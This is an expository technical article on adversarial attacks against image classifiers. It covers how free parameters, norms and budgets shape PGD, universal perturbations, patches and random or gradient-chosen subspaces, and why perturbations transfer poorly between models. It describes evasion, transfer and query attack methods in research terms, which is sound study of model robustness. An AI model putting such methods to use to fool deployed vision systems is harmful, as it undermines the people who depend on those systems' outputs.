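# Full-resolution perturbations and low-dimensional patches: how the number of free parameters affects attacks on image models

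## What an image attack optimises, and how its parameters are counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The group took pictures that a network labelled correctly, searched for the smallest change that would switch the label, and found changes that people can hardly see. Random changes are much less effective. When the group added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hard to read, a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular network, at less than a tenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to zero.

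NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies such attacks as evasion, meaning that the attacker changes the input to a finished model without altering its training. The attacker searches for a perturbation, which is a change added to the image. Attacks differ in how many numbers the attacker can adjust during this search. In a full-resolution perturbation (sometimes called a mask), the attacker can adjust every pixel value. In other attacks, the attacker controls only a small patch of the image, or a few settings that shape a pattern spread across all of it. These adjustable numbers are the attack's free parameters, and how many there are is a common explanation for why some attacks also work on unfamiliar models and others fail. Testing this explanation requires a way to count the parameters and account for everything else that limits the search.

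### Norms, budgets and what counts as success

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so its input dimension is d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. The image is x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the perturbation is δ, a list of the same length. The model f receives x + δ.

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual ones. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, regardless of how many values change. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose every one of the 150,528 values changes by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit brightness scale. The L∞ norm is then about 0.004 and the L2 norm about 1.5. If instead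 one value goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 1. The single-value change is therefore 255 times larger than the first perturbation under L∞, but smaller under L2. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm measures perceived similarity perfectly.

The budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. A common setting in work on transfer is ε = 16/255 under L∞, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 6% of the brightness range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of attacks on unseen models.

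Success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks are not comparable, so the attacker's aim also needs to be stated. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes, that means one particular label out of 999 wrong ones. The "target" of a targeted attack is this chosen class, whereas the "target model" is the model on which the attack finally has to work.

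Researchers count successes differently even when their attacks have the same aim. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) count every image the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. Their ImageNet network was about 73% accurate, so an attack that changed nothing would score around 27%. Other groups count only changes of label. Small differences between percentages from different papers may therefore mean very little.

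### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a method for finding the δ inside the budget that maximises the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y), a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. PGD starts from zero, or from a random point inside the budget, and repeats four operations.

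1. Take the gradient ∇ℓ of the loss with respect to δ. This is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value rose a little. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them.
2. Step. Under L∞ the attacker adds α · sign(∇ℓ), so that every value moves up or down by the same small amount α. Under L2 the attacker adds α · ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖₂, a move of total length α.
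3. Project back into the budget. Under L∞ this means cutting any entry of δ beyond ±ε back to ±ε. Under L2, if δ has become longer than ε, the attacker shrinks the whole of it to length ε.
4. Clip to valid pixel values: wherever x + δ has fallen below 0 or risen above 1, set it to 0 or 1.

A targeted attack computes the loss for the chosen class and takes steps that reduce it. With a single step of size ε, the procedure is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues take ten steps of size α = 1.6/255, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit of 16/255 on the last step. For targeted attacks, they allow 300 steps.

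This climb may not end near the highest point, because the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, taken from one collection of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. The peaks they found were far apart, but their heights all fell within a narrow range. They therefore conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence covers only small images, but it suggests that searching over every pixel value is fairly easy once the gradient is available.

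Step size can spoil a comparison between attacks with different numbers of parameters, because an experimenter who uses one step size for all of them may mistake a badly tuned attack for a weak one. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes δ never reached the edge of the budget, so the attack effectively used a smaller ε than the stated one. They derived a step size from a rough model of PGD as a random walk. Under L2 it does not depend on the number of free parameters, but under L∞ it shrinks slowly as that number grows.

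### What the attacker can see, and how many images the perturbation must fool

PGD needs the model's gradients. An attack is white-box if the attacker has these gradients and optimises and tests the attack on the same model. NIST's definition is broader and includes knowledge of the training data and the architecture, but only the gradients matter for PGD.

An attacker without access to the model's internals can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, a model they possess, and gives the finished image to the target model without having queried it. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target model and uses its outputs to improve the attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes cases where the model returns probabilities for all classes,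 scores for the top few, or only labels. Its basic method estimates the gradient by adding a random pattern to the image, subtracting the same pattern from the original, and comparing the two outputs. Averaging many such patterns, each weighted by the difference it made, gives an approximate gradient, and the attack then steps, projects and clips as PGD does. The effort a query attack takes is measured by the number of queries.

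NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker who sees at most the model's answers and knows little or nothing else about it, and "gray-box" for anything between that and full knowledge. Transfer experiments are often gray-box. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the surrogate and the standard target models are all ImageNet classifiers, so the attacker starts with a good idea of what the target has learned.

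PGD as described above produces a perturbation for one picture, and a new picture requires a new search. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single δ that works on most pictures. The norm of δ must stay within a budget, and adding δ must change the model's label on at least a stated share of natural images. They went through a set of training images in turn. Whenever the current δ failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would push that image over the boundary to another label, then projected the sum back into the budget.

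### Writing every attack as δ = g(θ)

All these attacks adjust some numbers, and a fixed rule turns the numbers into a perturbation. Let θ stand for the free numbers, k for how many of them there are, and g for the rule, so that δ = g(θ). The rule is the parametrisation and k is the search dimension. (Many papers use θ for the weights of the model. Here the weights never change.)

For a full-resolution perturbation the rule does nothing: g(θ) = θ, and k = d = 150,528.

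For a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels, θ holds the contents of the patch, so k = 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500. The patch covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, about 5%. Let m be a list with 1 at every position under the patch and 0 elsewhere. *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, uses the same kind of list. With θ laid out over the full image, the perturbation is δ = m ⊙ (θ − x), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because the patch replaces the pixels under it, the same patch gives a different δ on each image, and g depends on the image as well as on θ.

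In the third case, the attacker has 20 fixed patterns, each as large as the image, and chooses only how much of each to add: δ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θ₂₀p₂₀. Here k = 20, or roughly one parameter for every 7,500 values in the image. If U is the matrix whose columns are the patterns, then δ = Uθ, and the possible perturbations form a subspace V. This count assumes that the patterns are linearly independent. If one of them were the sum of two others, V would have only 19 dimensions, even though the attacker would still choose 20 coefficients.

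PGD needs little change to work on θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is Uᵀ∇ℓ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. Each of its 20 entries measures how well one pattern lines up with the pixel gradient. If none of the patterns lines up with it, the entries are close to zero and small changes to θ barely affect the loss. In the version Godfrey and colleagues write out, they step and project in the k coordinates, build the full perturbation Uθ, clip the image to valid values, and convert the clipped result back into k numbers. Their version needs patterns that are at right angles to one another and of unit length. The L2 norm of θ then equals the L2 norm of δ, so the same budget applies to both. Under L∞ the equality generally fails for patterns that overlap, because several modest coefficients can add up to a large change at one pixel.

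A parametrisation can also change the path that the search takes without changing k. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes one that Carlini and Wagner used, δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x. Here w has one free number for each pixel value, so the search dimension is still d. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x + δ always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

### Four quantities that get confused

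When people call an attack "low-dimensional" or "small", they may have any of four things in mind: the number of free parameters, the number of pixels the attack touches, the size of the change it may make, or the number of conditions that the perturbation has to satisfy at once. Conditions here are the images, positions and models on which it must work. The cases above, for a 224 by 224 image, look like this:

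| Attack | Free parameters (k) | Pixels touched | Permitted change to a value | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution, one image | 150,528 | up to 50,176 | at most ε, such as 16/255 | one image, one model |
| Full-resolution, universal | 150,528 | up to 50,176 | at most ε | thousands of images |
| Patch of 50 by 50 | 7,500 | 2,500 | anything from 0 to 1 | many images and positions |
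| Mix of 20 patterns | 20 | up to 50,176 | at most ε | one image or many |

An attack with fewer parameters does not necessarily make a smaller change to the image. The mix of patterns has by far the fewest parameters and can still alter the whole picture. The patch has a twentieth of the parameters of a full-resolution perturbation, yet it may make a much larger change. A full-resolution perturbation with ε = 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most about 24, whereas a patch that turned 2,500 black pixels white would have an L2 norm of about 87. An experimenter who replaces the full-resolution perturbation with the patch therefore cuts the parameter count but also more than triples the maximum L2 norm, perhaps without meaning to.

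Conditions are the easiest of the four to forget, because they don't appear in δ. A universal perturbation has exactly as many free values as a perturbation for one picture, but it is fitted to many pictures. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a perturbation fitted to 10,000 images changed the label on about 79% of unseen images. One fitted to 500 images had the same number of parameters but changed the label on only a little over 30%.

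*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar contrast between its patch and an earlier attack that fooled a classifier on most images by altering a single pixel of a 32 by 32 image. The patch had to produce a chosen class on any image, at any position, and in some tests on a model it had not been trained against, and it needed to cover a significant part of the picture. A single pixel was enough for the earlier attack because that attack was untargeted and dealt with each image separately.

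### The claim under test

The common claim is that the more free parameters an attack has, the better it does on the surrogate and the worse it does on other models. The reasoning comes from statistics, where a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in its data and then fail on new data. On this view, a search over 150,528 values can easily overfit to the surrogate, meaning that it succeeds by exploiting features the target model does not share. A search over 20 values would have to rely on features that more models share.

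The part about the surrogate is nearly true by definition when the budgets are equal. Every mix of 20 patterns is also a full-resolution perturbation, so the best full-resolution perturbation raises the surrogate's loss at least as much as the best mix. How much strength an attack loses by being restricted to a small subspace has to be measured. The argument doesn't hold when the budgets differ, as they do for a patch, which may change pixels by far more than the ε that bounds the full-resolution attack.

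No such argument supports the part about other models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain iterative attack, which is PGD under L∞ without a random start, fools its own surrogate on 99.6% of images and seven other standard models on between 7.5% and 36.5%. This gap may well be due to overfitting, but the parameter count cannot be the whole cause, because other attacks in the same table do far better on those seven models with every pixel value free and the same ε. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier observed that perturbations often fool networks trained separately, and suggested that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model". In their tests on handwritten digits, all 784 pixel values were free every time, yet the error that a perturbation made for one network caused in another ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The sizes of the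 perturbations also varied, so those figures do not isolate a cause either.

A fair test would change k while holding the budget and the conditions fixed. The experimenter would also have to specify which directions remain in the search, since 20 smooth patterns and 20 random-noise patterns have the same k, but there is no reason to expect them to fool the same models.

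## How the search dimension limits attack strength

Godfrey and colleagues came close to running this test for white-box attacks. They kept the model and the budget the same, restricted PGD to a randomly chosen subspace of k dimensions, and varied k. Because the directions are random, a larger subspace's only advantage is its size. Their results follow a short formula that they derived by analyzing the attack on a linear classifier.

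### The smallest perturbation for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and chooses the class by the score's sign. Here x is the list of the image's d pixel values, w holds one weight for each value, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and b is a constant. The images with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

Adding δ = Uθ to the image changes the score to w·x + b + wᵀUθ. To bring the image to the boundary, the attacker needs a θ for which wᵀUθ = −(w·x + b). The gradient of the score with respect to θ is wᵀU, which has k entries.

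Hölder's inequality limits how much a θ of a given size can contribute: |wᵀUθ| ≤ ‖wᵀU‖q · ‖θ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here p is the norm in which the budget is stated, and q follows from it. For L2, q is also 2. For L∞, q is 1, and ‖wᵀU‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Some θ always reaches the limit. Under L2 it points along wᵀU, and under L∞ it moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry. The smallest θ that takes the image to the boundary therefore has the norm

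|w·x + b| / ‖wᵀU‖q.

At full resolution the denominator is ‖w‖q, and the fraction is simply the distance from the image to the boundary.

Now suppose the attacker can change only k randomly chosen pixel values. Each column of U then contains a single 1, so θ and δ have the same p-norm for every p, and wᵀU consists of the k weights for those values. The q-th power of ‖wᵀU‖q is the sum of |wᵢ|^q over the k values. On average, a random draw of k out of d terms contains k/d of the total, so ‖wᵀU‖q is roughly (k/d)^(1/q) · ‖w‖q. The approximation holds only if the weight is spread over many pixel values. If a handful of them carried nearly all of it, the result would depend on whether the draw included them.

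The smallest perturbation is thus about (d/k)^(1/q) times as large as the smallest full-resolution one. An attack with budget ε succeeds on every image whose full-resolution distance from the boundary is at most

ε(k/d)^(1/q).

Restricting the search to k random dimensions weakens an attack as much as keeping all d dimensions and reducing the budget from ε to ε(k/d)^(1/q), so this smaller quantity acts as an effective budget.

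For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who wants to keep the same success rate has to increase the budget as follows:

| Free parameters (k) | Share of d | L2 budget needed | L∞ budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 37,632 | 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15,053 | 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 7,500 | 5% | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 1,505 | 1% | 10 times | 100 times |
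| 20 | 0.013% | 87 times | about 7,500 times |

The two norms differ because L∞ limits the change to each pixel value separately, while L2 limits the total length of the perturbation. Under L∞, an attacker who can no longer change 99% of the values loses about 99% of the possible effect on the score. Under L2, the attacker can partly make up for having fewer values to change by changing each of them more.

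Some of the L∞ increases are impossible on a real image, because pixel values only run from 0 to 1. A hundredfold increase from the common budget of 16/255 would change values by more than 6. The largest possible increase is about 16-fold, enough to compensate for restricting the attack to roughly 6% of the pixel values. In practice the limit is lower, because a mid-grey pixel can change by only half the range in either direction.

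### PGD in random subspaces

Neural networks are not linear, so Godfrey and colleagues used PGD to test whether the formula also holds for them. They used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they attacked a ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on 10,000 images.

They plotted success against the budget ε for many values of the subspace dimension k. The curves for different k were far apart because attacks in a smaller subspace need a larger ε to succeed as often. When they plotted success against ε(k/d)^(1/q) instead, the curves nearly coincided, so an increase in either k or ε could make up for a decrease in the other at the rate the linear formula predicts. This is good evidence that the networks behave almost linearly over the distances these attacks cover.

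At a fixed budget, success fell markedly only when k dropped below about 10% of d. The formula suggests that this reflects a large budget rather than a threshold in the network. Many experiments use a budget well above what a full-resolution attack needs, so the attacker can lose part of it and still succeed on almost as many images. Suppose nearly all of a model's images lie within an L2 distance of 0.9 from the boundary, half lie within 0.3, and ε is 3. With 10% of the dimensions, the effective budget is 0.95, and the attack still succeeds on nearly every image. With 1%, it is 0.3, and the attack succeeds on half. With a smaller ε, the decline would begin at a larger share of the dimensions, so the 10% figure does not apply to other budgets.

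The formula fails for p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. In that case q is infinite and 1/q is zero, so the formula implies that k has no effect. The error comes from the averaging step, because ‖wᵀU‖∞ is the largest of the k weights, and a maximum, unlike a sum, does not shrink in proportion to the number of weights sampled. The best L1 attack on a linear classifier puts its whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight. A random 1% of the values has a one in a hundred chance of including that value, and otherwise the attacker has to use the largest weight in the sample. How much more budget the attack then needs depends on how the weights are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, cutting the dimensions of a 224 by 224 image to 1% would raise the required L1 budget by only about 30%. If one weight were far larger than the rest, the increase would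 usually be much greater.

The formula depends on the ratio k/d. A search over 7,500 values covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image but 61% of a 64 by 64 one. Changing d is different from changing k, however, because the distance to the boundary may also change with the resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares models on versions of the same images at several resolutions and concludes that adversarial examples become easier to craft as d grows. In one of its collections, untargeted attacks became easier in the sense that each pixel had to change less. The mean squared change per value fell by a factor of about 15 as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 norm rose by roughly 60%.

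### Measuring the smallest perturbation directly

A success rate is no longer informative once an attack succeeds on nearly every image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, avoided this problem by setting no perturbation budget. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the label, first at full resolution and then inside a random subspace, and divided the subspace norm by the full-resolution norm. Their theory predicts a ratio of √(d/k), the formula above with p = 2. They derived it years before Godfrey and colleagues, but only for L2.

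The square root has a geometric explanation. Take an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions and measure its coordinates along d random perpendicular axes. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. A random k-dimensional subspace keeps k of these coordinates, so the part of the arrow inside it has an average squared length of k/d, and a length of about √(k/d). If the arrow is the direction in which the score changes fastest, an attacker confined to the subspace has to move about √(d/k) times as far to produce the same change. For a linear classifier, Fawzi and colleagues proved that once k is about 250 or more, this ratio of distances is within about 15% of √(d/k) with high probability. For very small k, the ratio varies much more from one random subspace to the next.

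Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, which is larger when the boundary is flatter. A smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary because the attacker has to go further to reach it. When the subspace has 1% of the dimensions (k/d = 1%), the ball's radius has to be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Because they could not measure this curvature in thousands of dimensions, they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. In one of the three settings, the slices' curvature was low enough to meet the condition for subspaces with only a thousandth of the dimensions. Slices can miss curvature in other directions, so they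 support the assumption of low curvature but do not prove it.

The measurements are more convincing. Fawzi and colleagues used 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for each image. They tested LeNet, a small early image classifier, in versions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ImageNet classifiers, VGG-F and VGG-19. The table below, calculated from their published ratios, gives the average norm of the smallest perturbation within the subspace as a multiple of the smallest full-resolution one.

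| Share of dimensions | Predicted | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The averages stay within 10% of the prediction throughout, but the spread between images differs between models. At 1/100 of the dimensions, the standard deviation was about 6% of the predicted value for VGG-F and 34% for LeNet on MNIST. An MNIST image has only 784 values, so a hundredth of them is about eight dimensions, and some sets of eight random directions work much better for an attack than others.

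A tenfold increase in norm may still leave a perturbation hard to see, because full-resolution perturbations are so small. Fawzi and colleagues show this with a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F mistook for an artichoke after each of three perturbations. With a single random direction (k = 1), the required norm was on the order of √d times the full-resolution norm, or nearly 400 times, and the noise was plainly visible. With ten random directions to combine, the predicted factor falls to about 120, and the perturbation was much harder to see.

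The k = 1 case also helps explain why random noise is so ineffective, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with handwritten digits. An attacker who adds random noise can choose how much to add, but not its direction. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to other norms and again found that their bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of image classifiers.

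In a last demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and in random sizes. The subspace had one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to notice, made the classifier mislabel a picture. The subspace was not truly random, as they acknowledge, but they did not choose it to suit the network. An attacker who chooses the directions with the network in mind can mount a far more effective attack.

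### Why chosen directions beat random ones

In the linear formula, the subspace affects attack strength only through ‖wᵀU‖q. Under L2, if the patterns are perpendicular to one another and have unit length, this is the length of the part of w that lies inside the subspace, which may have little to do with k. A one-dimensional subspace pointing along w contains all of w, so an attack in it is as strong as a full-resolution attack. For a 224 by 224 image, the subspace of all perturbations perpendicular to w has 150,527 dimensions but contains no part of w, so no perturbation in it changes the score, however large the budget.

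Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this observation into a theory of networks with two classes. A network's gradient changes from image to image, so a subspace may suit some images and not others. Let η(x) be the gradient of the score at image x, scaled to length 1. Its alignment with a subspace V is the length of the part of η(x) that lies in V, a number between 0 and 1. A subspace is adversarially viable, with alignment α and failure rate τ, if the alignment is at least α for all but a share τ of the images in the class under attack. (If V is random, the share also covers the random draws of V.)

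A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about √(k/d), the same square root as before. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), the probability that the alignment falls below √(k/d) − t is at most 2e^(−t²d/2). For a 224 by 224 image with k/d = 1%, setting t to 0.01 shows that the alignment has at most about a 0.1% chance of falling below 0.09.

The conference version of *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) includes an example in which an attack can succeed within a small random subspace. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed values, and the classifier has a linear boundary through the centre of the data. If the subspace has k = √d dimensions and the L2 budget is the fourth root of d, the attack moves about 68% of the inputs in one class across the boundary. With d = 150,528, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the perturbation has length 20,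 about 5% of the typical input length of 388. A full-resolution attack would need a perturbation of length 1 for the same result.

An attacker with access to the gradients can do better by collecting them from many images and looking for shared directions. The standard tool is the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue is the average share of the gradients' squared length that lies along its eigenvector. The attacker keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

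Let sₖ be the sum of those k eigenvalues. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that the average squared alignment of the resulting subspace equals sₖ. For a random subspace it is k/d, so choosing the subspace helps only to the extent that sₖ exceeds k/d. If the gradients pointed in every direction equally, sₖ would equal k/d and choosing would not help. If they all pointed the same way, as in a linear classifier, s₁ would be 1 and one dimension would be enough.

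Because an alignment can never exceed 1, a high average leaves room for only a few images with a low one. By the theorem, for any α below √sₖ, the fraction of images with an alignment below α is at most (1 − sₖ)/(1 − α²). If the leading eigenvectors account for 90% of the squared length, then at least 87% of the images have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A random subspace needs a quarter of all dimensions, or 37,632 for a 224 by 224 image, to reach an alignment of 0.5. The number of eigenvectors needed to reach 90% depends on the network and has to be measured.

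### From alignment to success

Alignment describes the direction in which the attacker can move, but success also depends on how far the image is from the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues estimated this distance by the margin, which is the score divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear classifier, the margin is the exact distance. An attack in a subspace with alignment α then succeeds on images whose margin is at most αε, where α replaces the factor √(k/d) used for a random subspace.

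Weaker versions of the bound hold for a curved boundary. If the gradient changes smoothly and ε is not too large, the attack succeeds on at least the share of images with a margin below αε/2, minus the failure rate and the share of images where the gradient is too weak to follow. If the gradient hardly changes near each image, the bound is closer to the linear one.

The smooth case has a limit on ε because a larger budget, though it never hurts the attacker, may not help. For example, if the images of the other class fill a ball and an attacker outside it can move only along one straight line, that line may approach the ball and then pass beside it without entering. If the boundary is flat, however, any line that is not parallel to it eventually crosses it.

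Low alignment guarantees a weak attack if the score is a convex function, which for a single input means a curve that bends only upwards. In that case, if the alignment never exceeds α, the attack cannot succeed on images with a margin above αε. Neural networks are generally not convex, so poor alignment at the starting image does not rule out success further along the path.

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their lower bounds with attacks on small networks. Two took 784 simulated values as input and were either untrained or trained only in their last layer. Another was a fully trained LeNet that distinguished the handwritten digits 0 and 8. In random subspaces of several sizes, the measured success rates were always above the bounds and, according to the researchers, close to them. They repeated the comparison with a single chosen direction, the leading eigenvector computed from 1,000 examples,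 and tested it on separate data. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the success rate rose quickly with the budget, again staying above the bound. The conference version adds tests on a ResNet, a deeper network, with CIFAR-10 images.

This agreement supports the theory less than it first appears to. The proofs cover networks whose weights are random or stay close to their random starting values, and the researchers state that they could not extend the proofs to fully trained networks. To draw the bound for the trained LeNet, they assumed that its gradient was constant around each image. The match therefore suggests that this LeNet behaves nearly linearly, as Godfrey and colleagues' results suggest for larger networks, but the theory does not guarantee this. The theory also covers only two classes, whereas an ImageNet classifier has 1,000.

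### Where the good directions come from

An attacker can choose a subspace based on the images or on the model. The directions in which natural images vary most are easy to find, but the model may be more sensitive to others. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied an extreme case where all the training data lie in a small subspace. They proved that standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients at right angles to that subspace, and that small L2 perturbations in those directions can fool them. An attacker who searched only the directions in which the data vary would miss these weaknesses. The result covers simple networks and idealised data, so it does not establish that ImageNet classifiers have the same weaknesses.

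Recent attacks use the model's gradients to find their search directions. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that act on visual input using a learned model of their surroundings. The attacker first runs PGD separately on each frame of a recorded episode, in 12,288 dimensions, using gradients from the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions these perturbations share, and the attacker restricts later perturbations to the small subspace those directions span. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) learns a subspace from gradients for use in query attacks. Low-frequency patterns can define a subspace without gradients.

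The number of free parameters, k, does not measure how much information the attacker used to choose the search directions. Once the attacker has computed the full gradient for one image, a perturbation along it has only its length as a free parameter, so k is 1. But the direction consists of d numbers computed from the model. Two attacks with the same k may therefore use very different amounts of information about the network. Random subspaces are a better test of the effect of dimension alone because the attacker chooses them without any knowledge of the model.

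### Patches and other models

A patch also restricts the attacker to a subset of the pixel values, but the formula may not predict its strength because those values are contiguous, not randomly scattered. If the 7,500 values of the 50 by 50 patch, 5% of the image, were scattered at random, their effective L∞ budget would be at most 0.05, or about 13/255, not far below the usual 16/255 for a full-resolution attack.

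The averaging step in the derivation, however, relies on values drawn at random from the whole image, and the values of a patch are adjacent. A patch over the object the model is recognising may cover much more than 5% of the gradient, and a patch in an empty corner much less. The changes are also far larger than those for which experiments support near-linear behaviour. A gradient computed on the original image may poorly predict the effect of turning one grey pixel white, let alone 2,500 at once. The formula can serve as a rough baseline for patches, but it cannot replace measurements.

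These results do not cover transfer to other networks. Fawzi, Godfrey, Dohmatob and their colleagues all optimised their perturbations on the network they tested. The formula contains only that network's weights, w. The length of the part of w inside a subspace does not indicate how well a perturbation chosen for w will line up with another network's weights.

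## Why a perturbation fitted to one model can fail on another

Making a transfer attack resembles training a classifier, which is fitted to a limited set of examples and then used on new ones. The surrogate and the attacker's own images correspond to the training data, while the target model and any new images correspond to the test data. Researchers often explain poor transfer as overfitting. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), for instance, attributes PGD's limited transfer to its tendency to overfit the surrogate.

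### Two kinds of training data

Suppose the attacker has N images and M surrogate models. The attacker looks for the θ that gives the highest average loss over all the pairs:

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(fⱼ(xᵢ + g(θ)), yᵢ).

A fitted perturbation may do worse on new images, new models, or both. Most transfer experiments test only new models, because the attacker gives the target model the same image used on the surrogate. A universal perturbation can be tested on new images as well as new models.

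Attackers usually have far more images than models. A standard result from learning theory shows why this matters. Suppose the attacker chooses among 2^B possible perturbations, so that it takes B bits to specify one, and fits it to n randomly drawn images. With 95% probability, the success rate on those images exceeds the rate on new images by no more than

√((B ln 2 + 3) / 2n),

whichever perturbation the attacker picks. A mix of 20 patterns with 8-bit coefficients has B = 160, so with 10,000 images the gap is at most about 7.5 percentage points. A full-resolution perturbation that may change each value by up to 10 brightness steps has B ≈ 661,000. The formula then gives about 480 points, which guarantees nothing, since no gap can exceed 100.

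Fewer parameters therefore give a better guarantee for new images, but the same formula is useless for new models at any parameter count if the attacker has only one surrogate. With n = 1, its bound exceeds 100 points even for an attacker who only chooses between two perturbations. The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, but a target model may have a different architecture from any surrogate.

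### Overfitting to images

The formula describes the worst case, and measured gaps can be much smaller. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted a universal perturbation to 10,000 images for each of six ImageNet classifiers, with an L∞ budget of 10/255. They tested each perturbation on 50,000 new images, first with the classifier it was fitted to and then with the other five. The last column below averages the results for those five.

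| Surrogate | Training images | New images, same model | New images, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 49.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 50.4% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 61.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

Each perturbation has about 150,000 free values, roughly 15 for every training image, yet its success rate drops by less than two points on new images. On other models, it drops by 16 to 43 points. The parameter count is the same in both comparisons, so it cannot explain the difference. The training data might, because the attacker used 10,000 images but only one model. Some of the drop on other models also occurs because some networks are harder to fool than others.

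Fitting a perturbation to more surrogate models does not necessarily make it as effective on unseen models as on the surrogates. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack on four convolutional classifiers at once fooled those four on at least 99.4% of images. It fooled four unseen models that wholly or partly use the transformer, a different architecture, on 32.2% to 67.5% of images.

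Perturbations do overfit to their training images when there are fewer of them. The GoogLeNet perturbation fitted to only 500 images had a success rate of roughly 30%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm runs until it fools a preset share of its training images, so the low rate probably reflects poor generalisation rather than a failure to fit. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that reaching 50% takes about 2,000 images.

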